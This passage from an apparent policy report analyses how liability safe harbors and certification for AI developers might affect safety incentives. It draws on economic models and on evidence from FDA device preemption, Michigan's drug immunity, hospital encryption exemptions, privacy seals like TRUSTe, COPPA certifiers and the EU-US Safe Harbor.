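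The size of the best bonus depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. When the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the model gives

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much measured work adds to that difficulty. The bonus should be smaller, or even negative, if the tasks compete for the worker's time (C₁₂ is positive), and larger if measured work makes unmeasured work easier (C₁₂ is negative).

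People who disagree about certifying AI may be disagreeing about the sign of C₁₂. If audits take up the time of the few engineers who would otherwise look for unfamiliar faults, a safe harbor reduces that search. If the test equipment and incident logs that an auditor demands also make faults easier to find, certification could increase both the audited work and the search for unfamiliar faults. We can't tell from theory which case is more common, and the answer may differ between a large laboratory and a startup with two safety engineers.

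A bonus makes measured work more attractive without changing the worker's other motives. Immunity also removes the threat of damages, which had given the developer a financial reason to do any work that prevents harm, whether or not anyone can observe it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar contrast in fast food, where franchise owners keep most of what their restaurants earn, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A certified developer is in roughly the manager's position. It may still care about its reputation, and its staff may care about safety for its own sake, but lowering the risk of harm no longer reduces the damages it expects to pay.

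### Who looks for new dangers

AI models and their dangers change quickly, so it matters when someone decides what care requires and who pays to find out. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards on this basis. The lawmaker pays to work out a rule, while under a standard each company pays to predict what a court will say. A rule is worth the initial expense when many people will use it, and companies are more likely to follow it if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

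By this reasoning, a prescribed process should suit thousands of businesses building similar customer service chatbots better than the few companies training the most advanced models. A rule for frontier models would apply to few companies and might be out of date within a year. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law is set from how detailed it is. A certifier could adopt a broad requirement in advance, such as investigating every serious incident, which would probably stay useful longer than a fixed list of tests.

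An outdated safe harbor can raise total costs. Suppose a new capability quadruples expected harm to 400/(1 + x). The best level of spending rises to 19, with a total cost of 39. A developer under full liability would raise its spending to 19 once it understood the change, but a certified developer would stay at 9 until the certifier revised its list, with a total cost of 49.

Someone also has to discover that the danger has changed. Suppose a $1 million research project has a one in five chance of revealing a hidden fault. If nobody finds the fault, it will cause $30 million of expected harm beyond the harm already in the model. Fixing it would cost $2 million. Under full liability, the project is worth 0.2 × (30 − 2), or $5.6 million, to the developer, well above its cost, so it goes ahead. A developer that pays for 30% of harm would save $9 million by avoiding the fault, so the project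 is worth 0.2 × (9 − 2), or $1.4 million, only just enough to justify its cost. A certified developer with full immunity gains nothing from the project unless the certifier requires it. Even if a customer reported the fault for free, the developer would have no legal reason to spend $2 million on the fix.

If the immunity excluded recklessness, a developer would have a reason to fix faults it knows about but, as with the RISE Act, little reason to look for more. Under negligence, a developer that skipped the project might also escape liability, because victims would have the same trouble proving causation as the dosing family had with the missing newborn tests.

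Certifiers and regulators may know things that developers don't. In an extension of Shavell's model, only the regulator knows about a danger common to all companies. If the companies badly underestimate the danger, a rule works better than liability, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company guard against a risk it doesn't believe in. A certifier that sees incident reports from many developers could spot such a danger early. But to find faults in a single AI model, the certifier would depend largely on what the developer chose to look for and report. The developer has another reason not to look for faults if it expects each one it finds to lengthen the next year's audit.

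### Predictions that evidence can test

The theory gives researchers several things to look for when legal protection begins, ends or changes.

- Companies should bunch at the exact level that earns protection. Those that used to do less should move up to it and those that used to do more should drop back. If careful companies stay well above the line, they must have strong reasons for safety other than the lawsuits the harbor removes.
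- A harbor should raise average spending where it asks for more than most companies already do, and lower it where it asks for less. Whether the law counts as "strict" or "lenient" in general should matter less than this gap.
- Companies should join more readily when their background liability is high. If few victims can sue, a demanding harbor should attract almost nobody, and removing an existing shield should change little.
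- Verifiable effort should grow faster than safety improves. Certified companies would produce more documents and run more of the listed tests, without a matching fall in injuries.
- Companies with full immunity should be slower to find and fix dangers that the certifier's list leaves out. The difference should be largest for new products, where the list is least complete.
- Uncertain courts should produce wasteful precautions when companies roughly know what a court will require, and neglect when they have almost no idea.

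To test most of these predictions, researchers need to measure injuries as well as spending, because higher spending after a safe harbor is consistent with both the good outcome (total cost 19) and the bad one (total cost 27.2). They also need a comparison group, because companies that choose certification may have been unusually risky or careful beforehand.

### Where the model is too simple

The example assumes that everyone knows the curve linking spending to harm. Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, so a legislature could not calculate that it should set the harbor at 9. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. For instance, a lax harbor would be less costly than it appears here if early spending achieved little and later spending achieved a great deal.

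Liability is also the only reason to spend on safety in the example. Real developers can lose customers after an accident, and regulators may punish them even if private victims can't sue. If those pressures alone led a developer to spend 8, a safe harbor at 4 would not reduce its spending to 4. The drop in spending should be largest for harms that customers never hear about and regulators don't cover.

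The number of products matters too. A developer with immunity at 9 pays nothing towards the remaining $10 million of harm, so it may release models whose benefits don't justify that harm. Calfee and Craswell describe the same problem with railroads, whose trains can set fire to fields beside the track. If the law controls what a railroad spends on preventing sparks but not how many trains it runs, requiring somewhat more prevention than would otherwise be ideal can partly make up for the lack of control over the number of trains.

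A model with one developer also treats a whole supply chain as a single company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates its fee with the businesses. A safer language model saves them money, but the supplier receives only part of that gain through the fee, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses, found that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the different result to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

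Finally, the totals leave out the cost of running each system. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four factors that decide between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they escape suit, and administrative cost. Courts spend money on a case only after someone has been hurt, whereas certifiers have to audit safe and unsafe developers alike. If accidents are rare and audits frequent, that counts against a safe harbor. But a single lawsuit over an AI model can take years and require extensive expert evidence, so either system could cost more to run.

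## What happened when product makers and doctors were shielded?

American law shields some manufacturers from injury suits once a federal agency has approved their product, but leaves others open to suit after a similarly thorough review. Some doctors have also treated patients who could not sue them. Researchers have used these differences to test parts of the theory. They have learned a fair amount about spending and new products, but much less about injuries.

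### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while a doctor was using it to widen the vessel. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled for the company, 8 to 1. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling blocks claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labeling, among others. A patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

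Most devices that need FDA review take a route called 510(k), which is easier than premarket approval. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey in which the average cost to a company was $24 million for 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not block lawsuits, because resembling an older device does not prove that a new one is safe.

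If the model counted as a medical device, the outcome of the dosing case would probably depend on how the FDA had authorized it. If it had premarket approval, the family's claim over the missing newborn tests would fail unless the engineer's memo showed that the developer had broken a federal requirement. If it had 510(k) clearance, the jury would see the memo and decide whether the developer had been careless.

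New drugs also need FDA approval, but it protects their makers much less. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth. Although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label, the Supreme Court let her keep her damages in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's permission. The law firm Spilman notes that Congress wrote an express preemption clause for devices, while the rest of the food and drug statute does not address preemption directly. Two years later, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the branded label and so could not have changed it.

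No agency approves cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. In *Geier* (2000), regulators had let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints so that several systems would come into use gradually. A verdict that every car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan, so the Court blocked the suit. In *Williamson* (2011), regulators had also let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for an inner rear seat, but mainly because they doubted that the better belt was worth its cost there. The Court found no federal policy that a lawsuit would defeat, so it let the suit proceed.

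Supporters of preemption argue that a jury sees only the person a device has hurt, while the FDA also considers the many people the device has helped. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) attributes this argument to Glantz and Annas. The main reply is that an agency has to decide before most patients have used the product. A Michigan senate committee heard that FDA officials have long regarded approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, partly because lawsuits can reveal side effects not established before approval (Michigan Legislature, *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, 2024).

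### Michigan's immunity for drugs

A 1995 Michigan statute gave drug manufacturers and sellers immunity from product liability for any drug the FDA had approved, as long as the drug and its label matched the approval when they left the company's control. A company lost this immunity if it had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. The immunity also did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had ordered them off the market. No other state gave drug makers such a broad defense by statute. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023, and the repeal took effect in February 2024 without reviving claims over earlier injuries.

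The immunity certainly kept some people in Michigan from getting compensation. Men who said the antipsychotic Risperdal had made them grow breasts shared in a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the claims of those from Michigan. The immunity also reached beyond ordinary injury claims. A court threw out a $20 million suit in which the state's attorney general accused the manufacturer of defrauding Medicaid over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Opponents of the repeal wanted to turn the immunity into a rebuttable presumption, as California's legislators did for a while with SB 813.

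There seems to be no convincing evidence on whether the immunity made drugs more dangerous, and comparing injuries in Michigan with those in neighboring states would not settle the question. A drug company tests and labels a product once for the whole country, so any extra injuries would fall on patients in Ohio as much as on those in Michigan. Michigan also has only about 3% of the country's people. In the earlier numerical example, a developer that paid for 97% of the harm it caused instead of all of it would cut its safety spending only from $9 million to about $8.8 million.

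The same arithmetic applies to AI models sold nationwide. If a safe harbor covered only injuries to Californians, who are about 12% of Americans, safety spending in the example would fall to about $8.4 million. Injured Californians would lose all their claims, but developers would change their behavior only a little. A federal safe harbor would affect safety spending far more.

The table sets out how approval and lawsuits fit together under each of these rules.

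| Product | Review before sale | Can an injured person sue over design or warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | FDA approves the individual device | Generally not, unless the company broke federal requirements (*Riegel*) |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | FDA checks that it is equivalent to an older device | Generally yes |
| Branded drug | FDA approves the drug and its label | Yes, over a warning the company could have strengthened (*Wyeth*) |
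| FDA-approved drug in Michigan under the 1995 law | Same | No, apart from exceptions such as fraud and bribery |
| Car | None; the manufacturer certifies its own cars | Usually, unless the suit would defeat a federal policy (*Geier*, *Williamson*) |

### Device safety and the threat of lawsuits

*Riegel* is more useful to researchers than the Michigan law because it applied nationwide and protected some devices but not others. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After the 2008 ruling, mass litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices, so the ruling reduced companies' exposure to lawsuits. The comparison does not show whether the protected devices later injured more people.

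*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that FDA approvals in high-risk product categories rose after *Riegel* compared with those in low-risk categories. This fits the prediction that companies with immunity will release more products. Some of the new devices may have been valuable and others may have done more harm than good, but approval counts don't distinguish between them.

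Galasso and Luo also studied what companies do while they are being sued, which bears indirectly on care. Mass litigation lasts about seven years on average. During that time, a sued company's chance of submitting a new device in the same category to the FDA drops by about 40%, and competitors in the category slow down about half as much. The litigation does not hurt the company's other products, and submissions recover around the second year after it ends. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since plaintiffs may present the change as proof that the old design was defective. This advice may explain part of the delay.

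Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation drew fewer reports of injury and death than earlier ones, and such reports made up a smaller share of the total. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the suits. If lawsuits push companies toward safer designs, blocking lawsuits should weaken that push. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device. Reports could have fallen because doctors used the new devices less, or avoided using them on the sickest patients.

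Whether victims sue depends partly on what the public can find out. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many malfunctions and injuries in bulk to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that more reports in the public database were associated with a greater chance of litigation, while additional reports in the unpublished one were not. In Shavell's formula, secrecy lowers the chance q that a company faces a suit, so the unpublished database gave manufacturers some of the benefit of immunity without legislation. AI developers hold most of the records of their own models' failures, which probably has a similar effect.

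Rogers offers more direct evidence on injuries by studying devices that lost legal protection. The FDA has moved many device types from Class II, where most products need 510(k) clearance, to Class I, where a company generally only has to register. Many of these moves followed a 1990 statute, when courts still gave many Class II devices substantial protection. Manufacturers of reclassified devices could sell new versions sooner, but could no longer defend themselves in court by citing their compliance with FDA requirements. Rogers compared the reclassified types with other devices that had similar records beforehand. Serious adverse events fell significantly after the change. For devices with insurance data, the result held after adjusting for how often doctors used them.

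Reclassification removed both the FDA's review and the legal defense, so the loss of either could explain the fall. Two findings point to the legal defense. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which have more to lose in court than small companies that can go bankrupt. When the FDA later deregulated another group of devices, after the defense had already disappeared, Rogers detected no change in safety. This is the best evidence here that a compliance defense can reduce care, and it matches the theory's prediction about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

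However, the study concerns mature products, such as ventilator tubing, whose faults engineers already understood. Rogers argues that lifting review too early, while companies are still discovering how a product fails, can increase risk. The most advanced AI models are at that early stage, so the study does not suggest replacing audits with lawsuits, though it does suggest that developers should remain open to lawsuits if the audit is weak. Compliance with the 510(k) process helped many manufacturers in court in the 1990s, but in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, judged the process insufficient to assure safety.

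### Suppliers who stopped selling implant materials

Fear of lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the material, won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

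DuPont then refused to supply manufacturers of any permanent implant. Other large suppliers also withdrew, some after similar suits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and many of the rest wanted the buyer to cover their legal risks.

To measure the effect on new implants, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into nearly 2,700 narrow technical categories. They classed a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, and compared these categories with all the others. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, but after that the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison implied,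 36% below the expected 1.54.

Lost supplies of materials seem to explain much of the decline in implant patents. To check whether falling demand or inventors' fear of being sued themselves was responsible, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold implants in the same US market but could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to those of foreign companies. Hospital data also showed no significant drop in implant operations, which suggests that demand did not fall.

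In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials and parts for medical implants from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and the material is not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. This only suggests that the act helped, because manufacturers had also been finding new suppliers and offering the old ones better insurance. Suppliers invoked the act five times in its first 18 years and won each time.

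The study measures innovation by counting patents and does not measure injuries, so it cannot show whether a missing device would have been a heart valve that saved lives or another implant like Vitek's, which the FDA had also allowed onto the market. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and companies at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate does not fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused. The findings support the prediction that liability reduces the number of new products. They do not show how immunity affects the care companies take, and DuPont could have done little to make a jaw implant safer anyway.

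DuPont's experience is a good argument for full immunity over weaker forms of protection. The law already favored suppliers of raw materials, and DuPont never lost at trial, but it had to pay to prove its case hundreds of times. A rule that treated its compliance only as relevant evidence would hardly have helped, whereas the 1998 act lets a supplier ask for dismissal at the start.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, where small startups depend on large suppliers and the harms are hard to predict. A startup might build a dosing tool on another company's general-purpose model, much as Vitek built implants from DuPont's polymer. If a few suits over medical advice threatened to cost the model's developer more than its medical customers bring in, it might stop serving them. But a developer can do more about safety than DuPont could, for instance by testing the model on medical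 questions or monitoring how customers use it. The 1998 act's exception for defective materials would also be harder to apply to AI. DuPont's polymer was sound but unsuitable for jaws, whereas when an AI tool gives a fatal answer, the parties will often disagree mainly about whether the underlying model was defective.

### Doctors and defensive medicine

The theory predicts that people who are unsure what a court will require may take wasteful precautions. Doctors are the usual example, and the American military provides an unusually good test. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied a period when active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals. Family members treated at the same hospitals could sue, and so could service members treated at civilian ones. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also used the closure of hospitals on military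 bases, which moved patients to other places of care for reasons unrelated to their health.

The study's abstract reports suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care when patients could not sue, "with no measurable negative effect on patient outcomes." In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said much of the saving appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests and stressed that 5% is a limited effect.

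This supports the prediction that immunity can cut wasteful care, but it is weaker evidence that immunity is harmless. Service members are mostly young and fit, so a small increase in rare injuries would be hard to detect. Their doctors also see them in person and still answer to colleagues and superiors if something goes wrong.

AI developers probably have fewer unnecessary tests to cut than doctors do. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually passes the cost on to a patient or an insurer, whereas a developer pays for its own tests. The dosing developer turned down tests that were well worth their cost, even though it could expect a lawsuit if an infant was hurt. Doctors also have some idea, from medical practice, of what a court will consider reasonable. Developers have almost no verdicts to go by, and Kolstad and colleagues expect too little precaution under those conditions, not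 too much.

Military immunity required nothing of the doctors in return. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) examined a conditional rule, which would protect doctors from liability if they had followed a designated clinical guideline. It estimated how such a rule would have changed the results of malpractice claims that closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1% of claims. Healthcare Dive reports three out of 970, or about 0.3%. The two figures could both be right if the percentage refers to a smaller set of claims.

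Kachalia and colleagues expected a larger benefit from doctors who had not been following guidelines and would start to do so. This matches the prediction that a safe harbor leads careless people to raise their effort to the required standard. The study could not test this, because reworking old claims shows how the cases would have ended but not how doctors would have behaved. However, a rule that so rarely changes the result gives doctors little reason to change their practice, unless they overestimate the protection.

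A guideline usually covers one decision, such as when to order a particular scan, so it protects a doctor only for that decision. An AI safe harbor built the same way would have protected the dosing developer only for the kinds of dose on the certifier's list, so the family could still have sued over a newborn's dose. The original SB 813 would have protected the developer on everything. So the Oregon result is no reason to think that a general certificate would rarely matter in court.

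### Immunity without an approving agency

*Riegel* protects a device only after the FDA has examined it, and the manufacturer generally needs the agency's permission before changing anything that affects the device's safety. No agency reviews most AI products this way before sale. The safe harbor bills would have relied instead on a private certifier or, in the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, on the developer's own published documents.

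This makes *Riegel* a poor guide to what immunity would do to AI safety. The FDA sets the required level of care high, so a company that wants premarket approval has to do a great deal of safety work whether or not anyone can sue it, and losing the threat of lawsuits may not matter much. An AI developer that qualified for immunity by publishing a safety plan would have to do far less, and the threat of lawsuits might have been its main outside reason to do more. A private audit could come closer to the FDA's standard, but an auditor cannot order a dangerous product off the market, and European auditors had certified the maker of breast implants that turned out to contain industrial silicone.

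AI models also change more often than implants do. If immunity covered only the version a certifier had examined, a developer might delay a safety fix to avoid losing its protection. If it covered later versions too, it would protect changes nobody had checked. The reasoning in *Wyeth* would avoid this problem, because it makes liability depend on what the company was free to change. Under it, a certificate would not excuse most developers for leaving a known fault in place, since they can correct a model as soon as they learn of one.

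## What happened with safe harbors in privacy and data security?

Like AI developers, companies that store personal data change their software constantly, and no agency approves it first. Privacy laws have offered these companies legal protection for encrypting data, joining a certification program, making a public promise or deleting listed details from records. Researchers have measured some of the results, and most of those are discouraging.

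### Encryption in hospitals

In the 2000s, American states passed laws requiring companies that lose personal data to tell the people affected. Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key. The exemption saves a company the expense and bad publicity of sending notices. It also makes lawsuits less likely, because the people affected may never hear about the loss. New York's exemption did not apply if the key was compromised too. Texas and Florida exempted encrypted data whether or not the key was safe.

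*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An industry survey showed which hospitals used encryption, and volunteers had collected reports of data losses from the news and state records. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized loss. Hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it.

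That comparison could be misleading, because hospitals with especially valuable data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it. Miller and Tucker therefore used the state laws to isolate the effect of encryption. In states that passed a law with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose law had no blanket exemption, the share rose only from 50% to 54%. From this difference, they estimated that adopting encryption raised a hospital's yearly chance of a publicized loss by about 1.5 percentage points, a large increase compared with the average of 1.9%. The increase came mainly from fraud by employees and, less certainly, from lost equipment.

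Miller and Tucker suggest that encryption gave hospitals a false sense of security. Staff may take less care of a laptop if they think nobody else can read it, and managers may pay less attention to which employees can open patient files. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a Detroit hospital nurse's car. The data were encrypted, but the nurse kept the username and password with the computer. Hospitals that encrypt to gain a legal benefit may also do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect patients. Miller and Tucker call their explanation speculative because they had no data on how staff behaved.

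The study does not show that encryption made patients worse off, because it counts publicized losses rather than harm, and a lost laptop may be harmless if its data are unreadable. Underreporting probably does not explain the result, because an exemption gives hospitals less reason to disclose losses.

A harder problem is that the method assumes the exemptions affected losses only by persuading more hospitals to encrypt. They may also have made hospitals that already used encryption less careful. In that case, the estimated effect of the software is too large, but the exemptions would still be responsible for the extra losses.

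The result fits the theory about verifiable effort. A state can easily check whether a hospital encrypted its data, but not whether its nurses keep passwords away from laptops. The exemption led to more encryption, which the law rewarded, but publicized data losses did not fall. Requiring that the encryption key also be safe would reward more of the work that protects data, although hospitals seem to have responded less to laws without a blanket exemption.

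### Websites with a privacy seal

TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices in the 2000s. A group of reputable companies founded it, preferring private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and could then display its seal. The seal worked much like the certificates in AI bills, since a private body judged the companies that paid it, although it did not give sites general immunity.

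*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the trustworthiness of certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

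Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in the comparison, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, while 2.5% of the uncertified sites did. Certified sites still did worse after Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site. They also did worse in a separate comparison of sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which excluded simpler sites that have fewer ways to fail.

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, meaning that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily. The study does not suggest that certification made any site worse. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of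 all members in January 2006 did. But Edelman had only current test results and had to assume that each site had always behaved the same way.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, which had circulated in draft. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's findings, because TRUSTe's privacy seal set no limits on spyware or the volume of email. A site could therefore follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is better evidence that the rules left out things users cared about than that members broke the rules. An AI certificate could have the same weakness, as the dosing model's test list did.

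A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) failed the tests, though the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. But applicants had to wait, the program issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new members. This is consistent with the idea that competition favors lenient certifiers, but two certifiers are too few to prove it.

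The FTC took action against TRUSTe in November 2014. According to the FTC, the company had promised to recheck every certified business each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) made the order final in March 2015.

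TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. Most of the affected clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). The lapse therefore looks less serious for any one site, but it also shows how long a certifier can fail to keep its promises before a regulator acts.

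### Certifiers for children's privacy

TRUSTe also ran an approved program under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). This program is closer to the AI proposals because its certificates have legal effect. The COPPA rule, in force since 2000, requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Industry groups can write their own guidelines if they protect children at least as well as the rule. If the FTC approves a group's program, it considers the group's certified companies to be in compliance with the rule. The group must assess every member at least once a year.

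This is roughly Ball's plan for AI, with the FTC in the role of the commission that licenses private certifiers. Ball relies on the threat of losing a license to keep certifiers strict. In COPPA's first two decades, only one certifier, Aristotle, left the approved list under that kind of pressure. The FTC had approved Aristotle in 2012, but warned it in early 2021 that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. The FTC found the reply inadequate, and its staff said they would recommend withdrawing approval. Aristotle left the program on June 1, before the commissioners could vote on its removal, and the companies that had paid it lost their favorable treatment. Aristotle denied intentionally breaking the COPPA standards, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*.

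The FTC removed only one certifier in twenty years, which could mean that the others did good work or that the FTC rarely looked closely. TRUSTe kept its approval, with extra reporting duties, after settling charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 reviews.

The FTC tightened its supervision of certifiers in 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires certifiers to publish a list of their members and each website or service they have certified. Their annual reports to the agency must name members that have left, include consumer complaints about violations, and explain how the certifier decides whom to discipline. Every three years, certifiers must also describe the technology they use to assess members. Their reviews of members must now cover data security as well as privacy practices.

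One certifier, kidSAFE, said that it lacked the expertise to review security programs and would have to raise its fees to do so. Another, the Entertainment Software Rating Board, objected that the change would turn certifiers into security auditors. The FTC made the change anyway, noting that the rule had always included security requirements and that a third program had been checking them for more than 20 years. The objections suggest that some companies may have held COPPA certificates even though nobody qualified had examined their security.

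The FTC decided not to make certifiers publish their assessments because it thought publicity might discourage them from recording problems or pressing members to do more than the minimum. It also added no new rules on conflicts of interest, although one commenter pointed out that certifiers gain from having more members and another that some might sell consulting to the companies they judge. In 2021, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau had called certifiers' dependence on fees from those companies a clear conflict of interest. Experiments in other industries have tested different ways of paying auditors, but the 2025 rule relies on closer reporting instead.

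None of this shows whether certified services treat children's data better than uncertified ones. The new public lists identify the certified services, which could help researchers test both groups, as Edelman did.

### The transatlantic Safe Harbor

Since 1995, EU law has restricted the export of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise with the US Commerce Department called Safe Harbor, which let an American company receive European data if it declared every year that it followed seven privacy principles. No outside body had to check the declaration. Enforcement relied mainly on the FTC, which could act against a company that broke its public promise.

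Galexia, a consultancy, checked the official membership list in October 2008. Connolly (2008) reports in *The US Safe Harbor* that the list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members. Only 348 passed a basic test of one of the seven principles, the requirement to offer independent handling of complaints. Many others had no accessible privacy policy, had one that did not mention Safe Harbor, or named no outside body that could settle a dispute. Galexia also failed 209 entries for choosing arbitration services that ordinary people could not afford. One such service charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and a $950 administration fee.

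The figure of 348 may be somewhat low. Galexia excluded about 150 organizations at a late stage because their privacy policies were available only on request or behind a password. Without that step, close to 500 might have passed. On the other hand, Galexia did not test the remaining six principles or examine how any company actually handled data.

False claims were common too. Galexia found 206 organizations whose websites claimed membership they did not currently have, and more than half of these claims were over a year old. Private certifiers such as TRUSTe had vouched for 36 of them. Connolly found no sign that American authorities had acted against any of the organizations. EU reviews in 2002 and 2004 had already raised similar concerns. Galexia (2013) later reported some improvement in compliance and enforcement but still found high levels of false claims.

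The EU's Court of Justice ended Safe Harbor in October 2015, in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The main reasons were American surveillance laws and Europeans' inability to challenge them in court, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an account by noyb, the group Schrems founded. All companies in the program therefore lost their protection, even those that had kept every promise. A second agreement, Privacy Shield, replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, and the court annulled it in 2020 for similar reasons.

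The current agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and also relies on companies certifying themselves. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, as Wery reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). An appeal by the French politician Philippe Latombe is still before the Court of Justice. Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) that more than 3,700 organizations were taking part in November 2026.

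In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. This was a new threat to the agreement because EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. The board of European privacy regulators asked the Commission to review the agreement. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were preparing another challenge, but American and EU officials told a conference in November that the ruling did not endanger the agreement.

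Galexia's findings are most relevant to AI proposals that require developers only to publish information about themselves. The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would both have granted immunity on that basis. Many Safe Harbor members did not even publish what they had promised, though anyone with a web browser could check. An AI developer would have a stronger reason to get its documents right, because it could lose its immunity in court if they were defective. But a court would examine them only after someone sued. The repeated annulments also show that a safe harbor is worth less to a company if judges may later strike it down.

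### Two ways to make health data anonymous

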